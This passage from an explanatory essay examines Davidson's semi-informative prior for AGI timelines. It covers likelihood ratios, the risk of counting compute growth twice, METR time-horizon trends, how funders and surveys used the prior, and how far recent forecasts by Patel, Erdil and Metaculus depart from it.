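With N = 300, the prior gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, 5.8% from 2037 to 2060, and 91.6% later or never. Suppose the AI capabilities seen in 2026 are ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2060 as if it arrives later or never, but equally likely whether it arrives in 2035 or 2055. The chance of AGI by 2060 then rises to 48%, but the chance by 2036 rises only to 15%, compared with 21% if the tenfold ratio applied only to arrival by 2036. A ratio of 100 raises the 2036 figure to 28%. Stronger evidence of this kind can't raise it above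 31%, because 31% of the prior's probability of AGI by 2060 falls by the end of 2036.

Much of the evidence for taking AGI seriously, such as computers proving famous theorems, makes it hard to believe that AGI is centuries away but does little to show whether it is ten years away or thirty. To judge that, a forecaster needs evidence about the speed of progress, such as METR's trend, and some reason to think the trend leads to AGI.

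The same result can also have different likelihood ratios for different dates. If models recover 15% of the gain from a human invention, that is strong evidence against fully automated research in 2026 and some evidence against it in 2027. It is hardly any evidence against AGI by 2036, because a model built ten years before AGI might well score that low or lower.

### Counting the same thing twice

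The 2.6% prior is based only on calendar years. The 6% prior can be based on computation, and it is then higher because developers have been quickly increasing the computation they use for training and will probably continue. This growth is also one reason time horizons have lengthened. A forecaster who starts from 6% and then multiplies the odds by ten because horizons are growing so fast has therefore counted some of the growth in computation twice.

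Going from 2.6% to 6% multiplies the odds by about 2.4. If the ratio of 10 already includes that factor, only about 4.2 is left to apply to the 6%, and the answer falls from 39% back to 21%. The true overlap is probably smaller, because better algorithms have also lengthened the horizons. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, one can either apply the direct evidence to the calendar-year prior or ask how surprising today's systems are to someone who already knows how much computation went into them.

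*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizable share of spending on computation and could no longer grow so much faster than the total. Horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures. If it does come, part of the recent trend was a one-off shift in how developers used their computation, and extrapolating the trend for a decade would be a mistake.

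Counting researchers carries the same risk. People joined AI partly because the field was succeeding, so a forecaster who treats the added researchers as extra trials and then adds the successes as evidence is again using related facts twice.

The pieces of direct evidence also overlap. Longer time horizons, record benchmark scores and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are all due in large part to reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Someone who gives each a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies them gets 27, which would raise the 2.6% prior to about 42%. If the three mostly share one cause, the combined ratio may be little more than 3, which would raise the prior to about 7%.

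Davidson's advice on this step was qualitative. He thought the gap between AI systems and AGI should lower the prior's probability of AGI in the next few years, by an amount that depends on how large the gap is, how fast it is closing, how steady progress will be, and how confident one is about all three. He named expert surveys and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's model of training compute as reasons to raise the probability. Economic history could support an adjustment in either direction. American income per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt a sudden acceleration, but several models fitted to much longer records of world output predict one this century.

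### How people have used the prior

Sarma and colleagues value the prior mainly as an outside check. They argue that models based on computing power and AI trends may all be wrong in the same way, while semi-informative priors draw on the history of technology more broadly. This use is sensible because forecasters in this small field read one another's work and share many assumptions.

However, the RAND survey misreports the prior's results. It puts the prior's central estimates between the 2030s and mid-century, but Davidson's central forecast gave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, and even his high forecast gave 35%. Language models did most of the survey's drafting, with people directing and checking it. The mistake hides the disagreement between the prior and the other models, which is what makes the prior useful as a check. A prior with a median around 2050 would broadly support those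 models, but with a median after 2100, their users have to justify the difference.

The check is also only partly independent, because nearly half of Davidson's 8% came from the two biological anchors, which he took from the same work that underlies Cotra's model. The versions that count years or researchers allow an independent comparison.

In one online exchange, a critic suspected that funders of AI safety work were giving Davidson's report far too much weight. The critic estimated that the average funder expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did. The critic thought funders should discard the report because such priors apply to any large engineering goal in AI. One such goal was passing the Turing test by conversing like a human, and the priors had failed to predict how soon that would happen.

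The failure is real but smaller than the critic suggests. With N = 300 and a 1956 start, the model gave a goal of that kind an 18% chance of success by the end of 2023, so success by then was no great surprise. But at the end of 2020, with the goal still unmet, it gave only a 0.8% chance over the next three years. A forecaster who looked at language models and said 20% would have given success about 24 times the probability that the prior did. That is a good reason to listen to forecasters who study the systems, but a weaker reason to discard the prior, which was supposed to ignore them. The LessWrong commenter who called the forecast "useless" objected instead to the assumption of equal trials, and the success of language models is not evidence for or against that objection.

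Karnofsky, a leading figure among the funders, used Davidson's report as one of several sources in 2021. He estimated a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His estimate for 2036 was close to the 8% from Davidson's prior, with odds about 1.3 times as high, but his estimate for 2100 was far above the prior's 20%, with odds eight times as high. Some of the difference arises because transformative AI is an easier target than AGI.

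Epoch AI reviewed timeline forecasts in 2023 and rated Davidson's the best outside-view model and Cotra's the best model based on how AI works. According to Sarma and colleagues, the review found the forecast from the forecasting team Samotsvety the most credible of those based on judgement. That forecast had a median of about 2043 and gave a 28% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030. Samotsvety's forecasters, who have good track records, were thus much closer to Cotra than to Davidson.

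Davidson later moved to more direct methods. His 2023 model of AI takeoff simulates how AI systems could speed up the research that improves them. In November 2026, responding to METR's assessment of Anthropic, he reported a strong update towards shorter timelines (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He said AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster, so less progress remained and it was happening more quickly. This is the fraction-of-progress reasoning he had excluded in 2021.

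He was more cautious about whether automated research would then cause an ever faster acceleration. He thought a doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power ruled out the strongest claims that such shortages would hold AI back. But shortages could still hold it back later, and some new algorithms may only work in larger training runs, which better research alone cannot supply.

### Where forecasters stand

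In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than researchers had said in 2022. The median answer for the full automation of labour was 2116. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median date for AGI of about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020, although its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most.

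Two forecasts from November 2026 show the range among people who follow the field closely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In a debate Patel published on November 27, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil co-developed the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which after 70 years of failure would give a median of 2096.

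One can calculate how strong the direct evidence must be to move someone from the prior to each of these views. With N = 300 and one virtual success, the odds of AGI within m years, after n failures, are m/(299 + n). To raise the probability to 50%, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio equal to the inverse of those odds, (299 + n)/m.

| Forecast | Even odds by end of | Prior chance by then | Ratio needed |
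|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 6.2% | 15 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 | 3.7% | 26 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | 2033 | 2.1% | 46 |
| Patel, November 2026 | 2030 | 1.1% | 92 |

The forecasts have different targets, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. A prior that counts computation or AI labour would reduce them, perhaps to a third of their size, but might count that growth twice. Even the more sceptical forecasters are far from the prior. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. The calendar-year prior gives AGI about a 0.5% chance by then, so moving from the prior to that forecast requires a ratio of at least 46.

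A general impression that AI has become very capable cannot produce ratios of this size. Even if the capabilities of today's systems made it certain that AGI would arrive by 2060, but fitted every year until then equally well, the prior would give only a 13% chance by the end of 2030 and 43% by the end of 2040. Patel's forecast therefore depends on evidence about timing, mainly the speed of recent progress and the expectation that AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people. The choice between a starting probability of 1/300 and 1/100 hardly affects the answer if that evidence is sound. It matters again if the trend covers only work that a computer can check, because most of the support for a date as early as 2030 then disappears.
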